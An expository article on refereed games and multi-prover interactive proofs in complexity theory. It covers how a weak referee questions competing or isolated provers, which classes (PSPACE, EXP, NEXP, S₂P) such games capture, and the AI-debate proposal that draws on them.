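# Refereed games and proof systems with competing or isolated provers

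## The referee, the two provers and the complexity classes

A refereed game is a model in computational complexity theory, the branch of computer science that sorts problems by the time and memory needed to solve them. A referee with little computing power must decide a yes-or-no question by questioning two provers of unlimited power who argue for opposite answers. A multi-prover proof also has a weak questioner and strong provers, but the provers want the same answer and cannot talk to each other during the questioning. Theorists have studied both models since 1988. Since 2018, AI safety researchers have drawn on them to ask how people could check the claims of AI systems that know more than the people checking them.

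Suppose a referee wants to know the output of a Boolean circuit C, a network of simple logic gates, on an input x. The output is a single bit, but the circuit has too many gates for the referee to evaluate, so the referee asks two provers. One answers 1 and the other answers 0. Kol and Raz (2014), in *Competing-Provers Protocols for Circuit Evaluation*, study this case and suggest applying it to cloud computing, where a customer gives the same job to two competing companies and can trust the result as long as one of them is reliable, even without knowing which one. Feige, Shamir and Tennenholtz (1990), in *The Noisy Oracle Problem*, compare the referee to a judge who hears two lawyers. Both lawyers have studied every detail of the case, while the judge has little time, and only one of the lawyers gains if the judge gets the facts right.

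### The definition

Write L for the set of inputs on which the true answer is yes. The referee is a randomised machine that runs in polynomial time, meaning that some fixed polynomial in the length of the input x bounds its number of steps. It can therefore send and read only polynomially many messages of polynomial length. The yes-prover tries to make the referee accept x and the no-prover tries to make it reject. Each exchanges messages with the referee in private. Gutoski (2005), in *Short Quantum Games*, states two conditions that the referee must meet, which with the usual error probability of 1/3 come to this:

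- If x is in L, some yes-prover makes the referee accept with probability at least 2/3, whatever the no-prover does.
- If x is not in L, some no-prover makes the referee reject with probability at least 2/3, whatever the yes-prover does.

The first condition is called completeness and the second soundness. Soundness is stricter in an interactive proof with a single prover, where no prover may convince the referee of a false claim. In a refereed game, a false claim may succeed against a weak opponent and only has to fail against the best one, so the referee's verdict is reliable only if the prover on the true side plays well. The two conditions are symmetric, so swapping the provers' names and the referee's verdict turns a refereed game for a question into one for its negation.

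The numbers 1/3 and 2/3 are conventional, because the referee can reduce the error by playing the game k times in succession and going with the majority. The prover on the true side uses the same good strategy each time and wins each run with probability at least 2/3, regardless of the earlier runs. By a standard bound, the chance of a wrong majority is then at most e^(−k/18), which is less than one in 20,000 for 180 runs. Repeating the game in succession adds rounds, however, so this method doesn't work when only one round is allowed.

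Having some gap between the two cases matters. Feigenbaum (1998), in *Games, Complexity Classes, and Approximation Algorithms*, describes an "exact" version in which the best yes-prover must reach a probability of at least 1/2 on yes-inputs and stay below 1/2 on no-inputs. The two cases can then be exponentially close, so a referee could not tell them apart just by replaying the game a polynomial number of times.

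Authors count the length of a game differently. Here, a turn is one set of messages in one direction, and a round is a question turn followed by an answer turn. Gutoski counts rounds in this sense, as do Kol and Raz. *Class Description*, a copy of the online catalogue of complexity classes known as the Complexity Zoo, counts turns, so its two-turn games are Gutoski's one-round games. Feigenbaum uses "round" for a single move by one player.

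### Five complexity classes

Theorists measure what a referee can achieve with such provers by comparing the questions it can decide with those an ordinary machine can decide within a given limit of time or memory. *Quantum Computational Complexity* (Watrous, 2008) gives the standard definitions of the complexity classes. Most of the subject involves five of them.

- P contains the problems that a deterministic machine solves in polynomial time. An example is to compute the output of a circuit from its full description and its input. The opening case belongs here: polynomial time can still be more time than a particular referee has.
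- NP contains the problems whose yes-answers have a short proof that a machine can check in polynomial time. Does a given network have a closed route that visits every node exactly once? The route itself is the proof.
- PSPACE contains the problems that a machine solves with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One example is generalized geography, in which two players take turns to push a marker along the arrows of a network, may use each arrow only once, and lose when they cannot move. The problem is to say who wins with best play.
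- EXP contains the problems that a deterministic machine solves in exponential time, that is, in at most 2^p steps for some polynomial p in the input length. *Class* EXP has among its hardest members a problem about games, which *On the Complexity of Succinct Zero-Sum Games* describes: a small circuit computes each entry of a huge payoff table, and the task is to find the exact value of the game. A circuit with 20 input bits for each player already stands for a table of about a trillion entries.
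- NEXP contains the problems whose yes-answers have a proof of exponential length, which a machine can check in exponential time. The route problem moves up to this class when the network has 2^n nodes and the input is only a small circuit that tells which nodes have a link between them. Writing down the route would already take exponential time.

Games of bounded length match these classes fairly neatly. In *Constraint Logic*, a framework that turns one simple kind of game into many, a simulation without players corresponds to P, a one-player puzzle to NP, a two-player game to PSPACE, and a game between teams with imperfect information to NEXP.

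Each class in the chain P, NP, PSPACE, EXP, NEXP contains the one before it. A machine can ignore the proof it is given, so P lies in NP and EXP lies in NEXP. A machine with polynomial memory can try every short proof in turn, reusing the same memory, so NP lies in PSPACE. Such a machine has only exponentially many possible states, so it either halts within exponential time or loops forever, and therefore PSPACE lies in EXP.

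Much less is known about which of the classes differ. The time hierarchy theorem separates P from EXP, and its nondeterministic version separates NP from NEXP. At least one of the three steps from P to EXP must therefore be strict, but nobody has proved that any particular step in the chain is. Nobody has even ruled out that PSPACE equals NEXP. So a rule change that raises the power of a game from PSPACE to EXP is a real increase only if the two classes differ, which most complexity theorists believe.

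### The perfect-information baseline

In the simplest refereed game, no information is hidden. The two provers take turns, each seeing every earlier message, and then the referee reads the whole transcript and names a winner. How hard are the problems that such a game can decide?

Suppose the game lasts m turns and each message has l bits, where m and l are polynomials in the input length. The possible courses of the game form a tree with a branch for every possible message, and we can find the winner by working backwards through it. The referee decides who wins each finished transcript. An earlier position is a win for yes if the yes-prover has the move and at least one message leads to a win for yes, or if the no-prover has the move and every message does. A machine can work this out depth first. It follows one line of play to the end, notes the result, erases the last message, tries the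 next, and passes each finished result up one level. At any moment it stores only the current line of play, one provisional result for each level, and the working memory for the referee's final check.

A game of ten turns with ten bits each has 2^100 possible transcripts, too many for any computer to list in practice. A search through them needs to store only the current transcript, which takes 100 bits, and little else. In general, such a search takes exponential time but only polynomial memory, so evaluating the game is in PSPACE.

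The search still works, with some changes, when the referee tosses coins during the game. Feige and colleagues add a third type of node for the referee's messages and label each finished line of play with the number of possible coin sequences that fit it and end in acceptance. Going back up the tree, the machine takes the maximum where one prover moves, the minimum where the other does, and the sum where the referee does. The answer is yes exactly when the number at the root exceeds half of all coin sequences. If p bounds the length of the coin sequence, the messages and the game, the search needs memory of the order of p², since it keeps one message and one counter for each node on the current path.

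In both versions of the search, the machine can evaluate each position separately only if each prover knows its position in the tree. A prover who has not seen the other's messages cannot tell certain positions apart and has to use the same strategy in all of them. The best choice at one of these positions then depends on the others, so the machine can no longer evaluate the tree one node at a time.

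The converse also holds, since a perfect-information game of polynomial length can decide any problem in PSPACE. Chandra, Kozen and Stockmeyer proved this in *Alternation* (1981), using alternating machines instead of games. An existential branch of such a machine succeeds if at least one continuation does, like a move by the yes-prover. A universal branch succeeds only if every continuation does, like a move by the no-prover. Alternating machines decide in polynomial time exactly what ordinary machines decide in polynomial space. The paper also shows that alternation moves other complexity classes up in the same way. For example, alternating machines with polynomial memory, whose games may last exponentially long, decide exactly EXP.

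Feigenbaum illustrates the match with logical formulas in which every variable carries the quantifier "there is" or "for all". The provers take the variables in order, with the yes-prover picking values for those under "there is" and the no-prover picking the rest. The formula is true exactly when the yes-prover can force a win. Suppose x and y can each be 0 or 1. "For every y there is an x equal to it" is true, because the yes-prover moves second and can copy y. "There is an x equal to every y" is false, because the no-prover moves second and can pick the opposite of x. The two statements differ only in the order of moves, which determines what each player knows when choosing.

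The opponent does not enlarge the class of problems the referee can decide in this baseline. If random coin tosses replace the no-prover, the class is still PSPACE, which is also the exact power of interactive proofs with one prover. But the opponent does make the referee's job easier. In the protocol of Feige and colleagues, the referee asks the prover who claims a win for White for White's next move, updates the board, asks the other prover for Black's reply, and continues to the end of the game without tossing any coins. With only one prover, a referee without coins can decide only problems in NP.

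### A short history

Researchers studied games with hidden positions before refereed games were introduced. *Universal games of incomplete information* (Reif, 1979) considers two-player games in which each player keeps part of the position private, and shows that the hardest of them are complete for doubly exponential time. The journal version, *The complexity of two-player games of incomplete information* (Reif, 1984), covers games that limit the space a position takes up but may go on for very long. These take exponential time to solve when positions are open and doubly exponential time when they are partly private. A milder "blindfold" variant, in which the second player may not change the common position, needs exponential space.

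In 1988 two groups turned to proofs with several provers. Ben-Or, Goldwasser and colleagues (1988) wanted cryptographic proofs that reveal nothing except that the claim is true. General methods of the time relied on the unproven assumption that certain functions are easy to compute and hard to reverse. To avoid this assumption, *Multi-Prover Interactive Proofs* physically separates two provers, like suspects who agree on an alibi and then sit in different rooms. The paper left open whether two such provers can prove more than a single prover can. Two isolated provers can prove exactly the claims in NEXP, while one prover is limited to PSPACE, so two can prove more unless the classes are equal.

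Feige and colleagues, who said that work inspired them, set the provers against each other and presented their model at a conference the same year. They showed that PSPACE is the limit when every prover hears everything, and called it a major open question whether private channels would let the referee decide more problems. Feige and Kilian settled the question in 1997. According to Kol and Raz's summary, one round of private questions gives exactly PSPACE, and polynomially many rounds give exactly EXP.

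Irving, Christiano and Amodei applied the idea to AI in 2018, proposing to train AI systems by having two of them debate before a human judge.

The table shows how the complexity class changes with the rules. The class coNEXP is NEXP with the yes and no answers exchanged. EXP^NP contains the problems a machine can decide in exponential time if it can get answers to NP questions, and *Rational Proofs with Multiple Provers* (2015) reports that refereed games can decide all of them when both competing provers forget. S₂P is the class for games in which both provers simultaneously send one message each to a referee who uses no randomness. For isolated provers with correlated answers, each prover's answer may depend on the other's in any way that doesn't reveal the other's question. *Polynomial-Space Approximation of No-Signaling Provers* (2009) credits the upper bound for two such provers to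 Preda.

| Rules of the game | Class | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Competing provers see every move | PSPACE | Chandra and colleagues |
| One prover, no opponent | PSPACE | Gutoski |
| Competing provers, private questions, many rounds, perfect memory | EXP | Kol and Raz |
| The same, one round | PSPACE | Kol and Raz |
| One turn: each competing prover sends a single message | contains S₂P, lies within PSPACE | *Class Description* |
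| Only the yes-prover forgets | NEXP | Feigenbaum |
| Only the no-prover forgets | coNEXP | Feigenbaum |
| Both competing provers forget | at least EXP^NP | *Rational Proofs with Multiple Provers* |
| Cooperating provers in isolation; two provers and one round suffice | NEXP | *Rational Proofs with Multiple Provers* |
| Two isolated provers, one round, with correlated answers that carry no message | at most EXP | *Polynomial-Space Approximation of No-Signaling Provers* |
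| Open debate of which the referee reads a constant number of bits | PSPACE | Feigenbaum |

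## How a referee's hidden questions raise the limit from PSPACE to EXP

A referee can decide exactly the problems in EXP, rather than those in PSPACE as in the open game, if it has polynomially many rounds, tosses coins that the provers never see, and sends each prover questions that the other cannot read. Koller and Megiddo (1992) proved the upper bound with an algorithm that solves any such game in exponential time, provided that the provers never forget what they have seen and done. Feige and Kilian proved the lower bound in *Making Games Short* (1997) by building such a game for every problem in EXP.

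The referee's coins have to be private. If the referee shows them to both provers and passes on every answer, the class stays at PSPACE, as in the open game. A public coin can surprise a prover only if the referee tosses it after that prover has answered. The games for EXP depend on private coins staying useful for longer. For example, the referee can use a private coin to choose a question for one prover in the third round and still surprise the other prover with it in the fortieth.

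### A test at a secret point

The referee catches lies with a test on polynomials. The whole numbers from 0 to 100 form a finite field if we replace the result of every calculation by its remainder after division by 101. Two different polynomials of degree 3 over this field agree on at most 3 points, because their difference has degree at most 3 and so at most 3 roots. A prover who should send the referee a polynomial P of degree 3 may send a different one instead. If the referee knows the value of P at one random point, and the prover doesn't know which point, the false polynomial passes the test with probability at most 3/101, or about 3%.

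A liar can reach this bound. To make the referee believe a wrong value at 0, it can add (t − 1)(t − 2)(t − 3) to P(t). This shifts the value at 0 by −6 but leaves the values at 1, 2 and 3 correct, so the lie goes undetected if the secret point is one of those three. If the liar learns that the secret point is 57, it can add t − 57 instead. The result is wrong at the other 100 points but correct at 57, so the test never catches it.

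The Schwartz–Zippel lemma gives the same kind of bound for polynomials in several variables. Two different polynomials of total degree D agree on at most a fraction D/q of all points, where q is the size of the field.

### From a computation table to polynomials

Kol and Raz adapted Feige and Kilian's method to circuits, and their protocol yields the game for EXP when the circuit is exponentially large. A machine that runs for 2^50 steps has a computation table with a row for each step and a column for each memory cell it could reach, which makes about 2^100 entries. Each entry depends on a few entries in the row above, so a few gates can compute it. If we ignore this small factor, the table is a circuit with 2^50 layers, where the first holds the input and the last holds the answer. Each layer has about 2^50 entries, which is too many for the referee to write down.

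It therefore works with the low-degree extension of each layer, a polynomial that matches the layer's values at the gates and is also defined at many other points. In the smallest case a layer has two gates, labelled 0 and 1, with values 5 and 8. The polynomial 5 + 3t fits both, and its value at t = 10 is 35. If a liar changes the 8 to a 9, the polynomial becomes 5 + 4t, which differs from the true one everywhere except at t = 0. In general, a lie about one gate changes the polynomial at nearly every point.

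For a circuit with 2^100 gates, Kol and Raz's formulas give labels with 16 coordinates, each between 0 and 99, and a field of at least 192 million elements. The polynomial has degree at most 99 in each coordinate. To specify one of its points, the referee sends 16 field elements of 28 bits each, or 448 bits in total.

### Where the two provers part ways

Both provers know the input, so an honest prover and a careful liar agree on the first layer. They disagree on the last one, because the referee would accept any final answer they both gave, knowing that one of them is honest. Agreement must turn into disagreement somewhere in between, and the referee can find such a place by binary search.

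For each layer it examines, the referee prepares a curve through the layer's points, with a single parameter t, and picks a secret value of t. It sends the no-prover only the point at the secret t, and the no-prover replies with the value of the layer's polynomial there. The yes-prover gets the whole curve and cannot tell which point matters, so it has to send a polynomial in t that gives the values all along the curve. The referee evaluates this polynomial at the secret t and compares the result with the no-prover's value.

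If the two numbers match, they are correct, because one of them comes from an honest prover, and the referee continues in the later half of the range. If they differ, it continues in the earlier half. After about 50 rounds, it is left with two neighbouring layers. It knows the true value at a secret point of the earlier layer and has two conflicting values for a point of the later layer. If the provers disagree even about the input layer, the referee computes that value itself, since the layer consists of the input followed by a constant.

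Kol and Raz save rounds by having the referee ask about many layers at once. With 2^50 layers and ten rounds, the referee can ask about 64 layers in each of the first nine rounds, then check the remaining stretch of at most 64 layers in the tenth.

Only a referee with two provers can search like this. In a related single-prover protocol by Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum, the number of rounds grows in proportion to the number of layers, because nobody contradicts the prover and the referee must work through every layer. That is feasible for a circuit of polynomial depth, but not for one with 2^50 layers.

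### Exposing the liar

The referee still has to decide which of the two rival values is false. Call the earlier layer's polynomial E and the later one's L. Each gate's output is an expression of degree 2 in the values of the two gates that feed it. For example, an OR gate with inputs a and b outputs a + b − ab. This translation of logic into arithmetic, called arithmetisation, is the technique that Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan developed and others used to prove that one prover reaches PSPACE. Feige and Kilian's game for EXP rests on it too, as Gutoski and Watrous recall in *Quantum Interactive Proofs with Competing Provers* (2005). It leads to the formula

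L(z) = sum over all pairs of gate labels u, v of c(z, u, v) · E(u) · E(v),

in which the coefficient c depends on the wiring of the circuit but not on the input. With labels of 16 coordinates, the sum has 100^32 terms.

The referee can check such a sum without adding it up, by removing one variable at a time. Take g(u, v) = u²v + 3u + 1 over the field of 101 elements, and let u and v each be 0 or 1. The four values are 1, 1, 4 and 5, which sum to 11. An honest prover sums over v only and sends u² + 6u + 2. The referee confirms that this polynomial's values at 0 and 1, which are 2 and 9, add up to 11. A liar who claims that the sum is 12 has to send a different polynomial, such as u² + 7u + 2, whose values 2 and 10 add up to 12. The referee then draws a random u, say 20. The true polynomial gives 17 there, and the liar's gives 37, so the liar now has to defend a false claim about a sum with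 one variable fewer. When no variables remain, the claim concerns a single value of g, and the referee compares it with the true value.

In the circuit, that value depends on E at two points, u and v. The referee doesn't know E, but the curve it sent to the yes-prover for the earlier layer passes through u at t = 0 and v at t = 1, so the yes-prover's polynomial for that curve gives both values. During the search, the referee tested this polynomial at the secret t. For the sizes given above, a false polynomial passes this test with probability below 1%.

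A yes-prover that had seen the no-prover's question could cheat at this step. It would find where the no-prover's point lies on its own curve, then send a polynomial that is right at that point and wrong at u and v. This is the same trick as adding t − 57 in the small test.

In the single-prover method, the referee reveals each random value only after receiving the prover's polynomial, so each variable takes a round. Kol and Raz avoid these rounds by dividing the work between two provers. For each variable, the yes-prover receives a curve and the no-prover receives a line that starts at a secret point of that curve. The yes-prover's next curve passes through the hundred points formed by adding one more coordinate to a secret point of the line. Each prover replies with polynomials for its own curves or lines, and the referee checks every reply against the other prover's replies at a point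 the sender cannot identify.

The referee runs these tests in a fixed order, starting at the earlier layer, whose value it trusts. If a reply fails, the prover that sent it loses, because the referee has already checked everything it compared the reply with. If all replies pass, the referee learns the value of L at the disputed point, and the prover that gave a different value there loses.

The small chances of error don't add up over the many tests, because only the first false reply matters. If it fails its test, the referee names the liar and stops. A run has at most one first false reply, so the 1% bound covers the whole chain of tests.

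The secrecy doesn't depend on any unproven assumption about codes. The referee starts each line at a secret point on the curve and picks the line at random from those through that point. Every other point on the line is then uniformly distributed, whatever the starting point was. The referee builds all later questions from one of these other points, so the later questions that the yes-prover receives contain no information about where the line began. Kol and Raz prove this for the yes-prover's curves and, in the same way, for the no-prover's lines.

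The referee must also avoid revealing its test points too early. To finish the check, it needs the coefficient c(z, u, v) for one choice of z, u and v, which it may not have time to compute for a large circuit. In the simplest version, it waits until all other answers are in, reveals z, u and v to both provers, and asks for the coefficient. If the provers disagree, it settles that small question with a one-round game of the kind that Feige and Kilian built for PSPACE. Kol and Raz wanted to save the extra round, but if the referee sent the three points earlier, each prover would learn where its polynomials would be tested. So the referee asks each prover for the coefficient along the curve or line that the prover already has, and neither learns anything new.

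For a circuit with a regular layout, like the one made from a computation table, the referee's total work is polynomial in the logarithm of the table's size, and therefore polynomial in the length of the input. The honest prover's work is polynomial in the size of the whole table, so it needs exponential time but not unlimited power.

### Solving a game with hidden information

Proving the upper bound requires a method for finding the value of any refereed game, which is the probability that the referee accepts when both provers play optimally. The node-by-node search no longer works, and a small game with one hidden bit illustrates a method that can replace it.

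The referee tosses a coin and shows it to the yes-prover only. The yes-prover reports heads or tails and may lie. If it reports tails, the referee accepts with probability 1/3. If it reports heads, the referee asks the no-prover whether to believe the report. If the no-prover believes it, the referee accepts with probability 2/3. If the no-prover challenges it, the referee accepts exactly when the coin really shows heads.

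If the no-prover could see the coin, it would believe a true report of heads, which gives the yes-prover 2/3 instead of 1, and challenge a false one. The yes-prover would then get 2/3 on heads and 1/3 by admitting tails, for an average of 1/2. When the coin is hidden, the no-prover cannot tell a true report of heads from a false one, so game theorists say that the two cases belong to one information set. The no-prover's best answer then depends on how often the yes-prover lies.

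The hidden version is still easy to write as a linear programme, which is a problem of maximising a linear expression under linear constraints. Let a and b be the probabilities that the yes-prover reports heads and tails when the coin shows heads, and let c and d be the same probabilities when it shows tails. Then a + b = 1 and c + d = 1, and none of the four is negative. Since each side of the coin has probability 1/2, reports of tails contribute (b + d)/6 to the probability of acceptance. Reports of heads contribute (a + c)/3 if the no-prover believes them and a/2 if it challenges them. The no-prover picks whichever is smaller. Writing q for that smaller amount, the yes-prover's problem is to

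- maximise (b + d)/6 + q
- subject to q ≤ (a + c)/3, q ≤ a/2, a + b = 1, c + d = 1, and a, b, c, d ≥ 0.

Moving probability from b to a loses 1/6 per unit but raises both limits on q by at least 1/3, so the best choice is a = 1 and b = 0. The yes-prover therefore always reports heads truthfully. This leaves (1 − c)/6 plus the smaller of (1 + c)/3 and 1/2. The sum is 1/2 + c/6 for c below 1/2 and 2/3 − c/6 for c above it, so it is largest at c = 1/2, which means the yes-prover should lie half the time when the coin lands tails. Hiding the coin raises the value of the game from 1/2 to 7/12.

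The game also shows why the provers must randomise. The yes-prover can guarantee only 1/2 if it never lies, because the no-prover will believe every report of heads, or if it always lies, because the no-prover will challenge every report. A no-prover that always believes, or always challenges, lets the yes-prover reach 2/3. If the no-prover instead challenges half of the time, it holds the yes-prover to 7/12, which the yes-prover can also guarantee by randomising. Feigenbaum calls mixed strategies essential to the definition of these games for this kind of reason. In the game for EXP, the honest prover needs no coins of its own because the truth fixes all its answers, but the upper bound has to cover every referee, including those whose games reward bluffing.

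### The sequence form

The difficulty in longer games is keeping the linear programme small. The textbook method assigns a probability to every complete plan a prover could follow. In a ten-round game where a prover receives a one-bit question and sends a one-bit answer each round, a complete plan must fix an answer for every possible series of questions. There are 2 + 4 + ... + 1,024 = 2,046 such series, so there are 2^2046 plans, a number with 616 digits.

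Koller, Megiddo and von Stengel found a smaller description in 1994, the sequence form. It has one variable for each sequence of questions and answers that a prover can go through. Write x(s) for the weight of a sequence s, which is the product of the probabilities that the prover attaches to its own answers along s. The weights must satisfy three conditions:

- The empty sequence has weight 1.
- For every sequence s and every question that can follow it, the weights of the sequences that extend s by that question and one of its possible answers add up to x(s).
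- No weight is negative.

Any weights that satisfy the conditions come from a strategy. After the sequence s, the prover gives each answer with probability equal to the weight of the extended sequence divided by x(s), and it can answer arbitrarily when x(s) = 0. The ten-round game has 1,398,101 sequences for each prover, including the empty one, compared with 2^2046 plans.

The opponent is handled as in the coin game. Each of its information sets has a variable q, the amount that the yes-prover still secures from that point on. For each answer available to the opponent there, one linear constraint keeps q from exceeding what the yes-prover would get if the opponent chose that answer. This amount is the sum of the payoffs from games that end there, weighted by x and by the referee's coins, and the q values of the opponent's next information sets. The size of the programme grows in proportion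 to the game tree. Miltersen and Sørensen describe the method in *Computing sequential equilibria for two-player games*. They note that the strategies it finds are optimal against a good opponent but may respond badly after the opponent has made a mistake, and they add constraints to fix this. The weakness doesn't affect the complexity class, because the referee's decision depends only on the value of the game.

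The second condition requires perfect recall. A prover that remembers its own questions and answers knows which sequence s it has gone through, so each of its information sets has a single s and the condition makes sense. If the prover forgets whether its first answer was 0 or 1, the two histories merge into one information set, and it must answer the second question with the same probabilities after either of them. This requires two ratios of weights to be equal, which is not a linear condition. Koller and Megiddo proved that finding what a forgetful player can guarantee is NP-hard, and that the player's best behaviour strategy may require irrational probabilities, whereas a linear programme with rational coefficients always has a rational optimal solution if it has an optimal solution at all.

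A machine can now compute the value of a polynomial-length refereed game in exponential time. Let the polynomial p bound the total number of bits in the referee's coin sequence and both provers' messages. The game has at most 2^p complete runs, and the machine can play the referee in each of them, so it can write down the linear programme in exponential time. Solving a linear programme takes time polynomial in its size, and a polynomial in 2^p is still 2 to the power of a polynomial, so finding the value also takes exponential time. The machine accepts if the value is at least 1/2.

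The algorithm computes the exact value, so it places even the "exact" games, which have no gap, in EXP. According to Feigenbaum, she, Koller and Shor had already shown in 1995 that exact games with perfect recall can decide every problem in EXP. They left open whether games with a clear gap can do the same, and Feige and Kilian's construction showed that they can when the number of rounds is polynomial.

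### Quantum messages

Gutoski and Watrous (2008) proved in *Toward a General Theory of Quantum Games* that the class stays at EXP when the referee and provers exchange quantum messages. This holds even though no game tree can list a quantum prover's options, since the prover has a continuum of possible actions in each round and can keep quantum information in memory between rounds. The best earlier upper bound was the set of problems in both NEXP and coNEXP.

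Their proof describes a prover's entire strategy over n rounds by a single matrix, whose rows and columns correspond to possible series of questions and answers. The matrix must be positive semidefinite, the matrix counterpart of a nonnegative number. It must also satisfy a linear condition for each round: taking the partial trace over the last answer, the quantum version of summing over it, must give the matrix of a strategy with one round fewer, unaffected by the last question. When all entries off the diagonal are zero, the strategy is classical, the diagonal holds the weights x(s), and the linear conditions are those of the sequence form.

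The rest of the argument follows the classical one. When one prover's matrix is fixed, the probability of each verdict is linear in the other's, so finding the best strategy can be written as a semidefinite programme, an extension of linear programming to positive semidefinite matrices. Its size is polynomial in the dimensions of the message spaces, which are exponential in the length of the input. Known algorithms solve these programmes efficiently to any precision the referee's gap requires, so exponential time suffices again. The provers' quantum memory does not change this, because Gutoski and Watrous show that a prover never needs a memory of larger dimension than the questions and answers exchanged so far.

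The case of quantum provers and an ordinary referee is simpler. The referee in effect measures every message on arrival, so it is left with classical bits. The provers could also share entangled particles before the game, which would let them correlate their answers in ways that shared randomness doesn't allow. But they are opponents, and any correlation that helps one hurts the other, so they cannot both want to use it. Shared entanglement can be an advantage for provers who cooperate.

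## Games with one or two messages per player

The games that reach EXP run for many rounds, but in the shortest refereed game the referee asks no questions. Each prover writes one message without seeing the other's, and the referee reads both and names a winner.

### One sealed message each

A referee can use two competing provers to decide whether the shortest round trip through a list of towns, with distances in whole kilometres, has an even length. The yes-prover argues that it does, and the no-prover argues that it doesn't. Each sends the referee one round trip without seeing the other's, and the referee accepts if the shorter trip has an even length. If the shortest possible length is even, the yes-prover wins by sending a shortest trip, because any rival trip is longer or has the same even length. If it is odd, the no-prover wins in the same way. With only one prover, the referee could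 add up the length of a trip but would have no known quick way to check that no shorter one exists.

Russell and Sundaram (1995), in *Symmetric Alternation Captures BPP*, defined the class S₂P for games of this kind, prompted by a question from Feige. Canetti introduced it independently at about the same time. A problem belongs to S₂P if there is a deterministic polynomial-time test R(x, y, z) that satisfies two conditions, where y and z are messages of polynomial length:

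- If x is a yes-input, there is a y such that R(x, y, z) = 1 for every z.
- If x is a no-input, there is a z such that R(x, y, z) = 0 for every y.

For a fixed x, the referee's decisions form a table with a column for each message of the yes-prover and a row for each message of the no-prover, where 1 means accept and 0 means reject. The conditions for S₂P require the table for every x to have a column of 1s or a row of 0s. A table cannot have both, because the column and the row would cross, but it can have neither. For example, if each prover sends one bit and the referee accepts when the bits are equal, neither prover has a message that always wins.

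Whoever speaks second wins the one-bit game, so it matters whether one side speaks first. If the yes-prover does, the no-prover can win with a different reply to each message. These games decide the problems in the class Σ₂P, or Π₂P if the no-prover speaks first. The two classes form the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, in which level k corresponds to k alternating messages. A message that beats every opposing message in the sealed game also wins in either order, so S₂P lies in both classes. Nobody knows whether S₂P is smaller than their intersection.

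The method of the sealed trips works more generally. Russell and Sundaram show that S₂P contains P^NP, the problems that a machine can solve in polynomial time if it can get answers to NP questions. Each prover submits a full record of the machine's run, with an answer to every question and a proof for every "yes". The referee finds the first answer on which the two records differ. If both records are properly formed, they contain the same question there, and one answers "yes" and the other "no". The referee checks the proof attached to the "yes" to learn which record to believe.

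The referee doesn't have to know in advance which prover argues for which answer. Cai (2001), in *S^p_2 ⊆ ZPP^NP*, sketches a conversion between the definition above and Canetti's, under which either prover can make the referee reach the correct answer. Each prover adds a bit to its message to indicate which answer it defends. If both defend the same answer, the referee gives that answer. Otherwise, it applies R with each message in the position for the answer its prover defends.

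### A substitute for the referee's coins

The referee in S₂P tosses no coins, yet S₂P contains BPP, the problems that a machine with coins solves in polynomial time with a small chance of error. The referee can't let one prover choose the coin results, since that prover would choose results that favor it. In Russell and Sundaram's proof, both provers send lists of coin results, and the prover arguing for the correct answer always has a list that wins against every list from the other.

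Suppose a machine tosses 100 coins and errs on at most one in 2^20 of the possible results, or about one in a million. Call a result good if it makes the machine accept. Nearly all results are good on a yes-input, and hardly any are on a no-input. The yes-prover sends 100 shifts and the no-prover sends 10,000 test points, each a string of 100 bits. The referee shifts a test point by flipping its bits wherever the shift has a 1. It accepts if every test point has at least one shift that turns it into a good result. Checking this takes at most a million runs of the machine.

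On a yes-input, 100 random shifts all fail for a given test point with probability at most (2^−20)^100 = 2^−2000. There are only 2^100 possible test points, so the shifts almost certainly work for all of them, and a list of shifts that always wins must exist. On a no-input, for any fixed list of shifts, the probability that some shift turns a random test point into a good result is at most 100/2^20, about one in 10,000. The chance that this happens for all 10,000 random test points is below 2^−130,000. There are only 2^10,000 possible lists of shifts, so some list of test points defeats all of them. Neither argument gives a quick way to find the winning list, but the provers have unlimited computing power.

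By the same argument, games with sealed messages stay within S₂P even if the referee tosses coins, as long as the side that should win has a single message that succeeds with high probability against every message the other side could send.

### How a machine can find the winner alone

Cai proved that S₂P lies in ZPP^NP, the class of problems solved by randomized polynomial-time machines with an NP oracle that never give a wrong answer but sometimes give no answer. Such a machine has to work out which prover has a winning message without receiving messages from either prover.

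Cai's machine builds up a list of messages for the yes-prover. A message of the no-prover is a survivor if it beats everything on the list. The machine first checks whether a survivor exists. If not, no single message of the no-prover beats all of the yes-prover's messages, so x must be a yes-input. Otherwise, the machine uses NP questions to draw a random sample of survivors, then searches for a message of the yes-prover that beats the whole sample. If no such message exists, x must be a no-input. If one does, the machine adds it to the list and repeats the process.

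The new message very probably eliminates at least half of the survivors. We call a message poor if it beats fewer than half of them. If messages have 1,000 bits, a poor message beats 2,000 random survivors with probability below 2^−2000. There are at most 2^1000 poor messages, so the chance that any of them beats all 2,000 is below 2^−1000. After about 980 stages, about a million survivors remain at most, and the machine can ask whether each one beats every message of the yes-prover. Cai's machine needs more samples because the ones it can draw are not perfectly uniform. An unlucky sample only makes the machine run longer, because it bases each verdict on a fact it has established about the table.

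*Yet Another Proof that BPP ⊆ PH* (Volkovich, 2026) shows that two NP queries are enough for BPP alone. The machine uses a random hash function to sort the possible coin results into boxes, then asks whether any box holds unusually many accepting results and whether any box holds unusually many rejecting ones.

Sealed messages also strengthen a theorem of Karp and Lipton about satisfiability, the problem of whether a logical formula has a solution. Suppose that small circuits could solve satisfiability. In a typical Π₂P problem, the answer is yes exactly when every string s produces a formula with a solution. The yes-prover sends a circuit for satisfiability, and the no-prover sends a string s. The referee uses the circuit to look for a solution to the formula that s produces and accepts if it finds one. On a yes-input, a correct circuit always leads to a solution. On a no-input, the no-prover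 picks an s whose formula has no solution, so the referee rejects whatever circuit it receives. Π₂P would then lie in S₂P, and the polynomial hierarchy would collapse to S₂P. Cai credits this observation to Samik Sengupta.

### When the provers need to randomise

Most tables have neither a column of 1s nor a row of 0s, and a prover then does better by choosing its message at random. In the one-bit game, each prover can guarantee itself a 1/2 chance of winning by tossing a coin. *On the Complexity of Succinct Zero-Sum Games* covers the general case, in which a small circuit represents the table.

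An optimal strategy may spread its probability over all 2^1000 messages of 1,000 bits. *Simple Strategies for Large Zero-Sum Games*, by Lipton and Young, shows that a prover does nearly as well by choosing uniformly from a short list. Draw k messages at random from the optimal strategy and fix one message of the opponent. By a standard bound, the average result of the k messages against it falls short of the game's value by more than ε with probability at most e^(−2kε²). If the opponent has N messages, the chance that the list falls short by more than ε against any of them is at most N · e^(−2kε²). This is below 1 once k exceeds ln N / (2ε²), so some list comes within ε of the game's value against every message.

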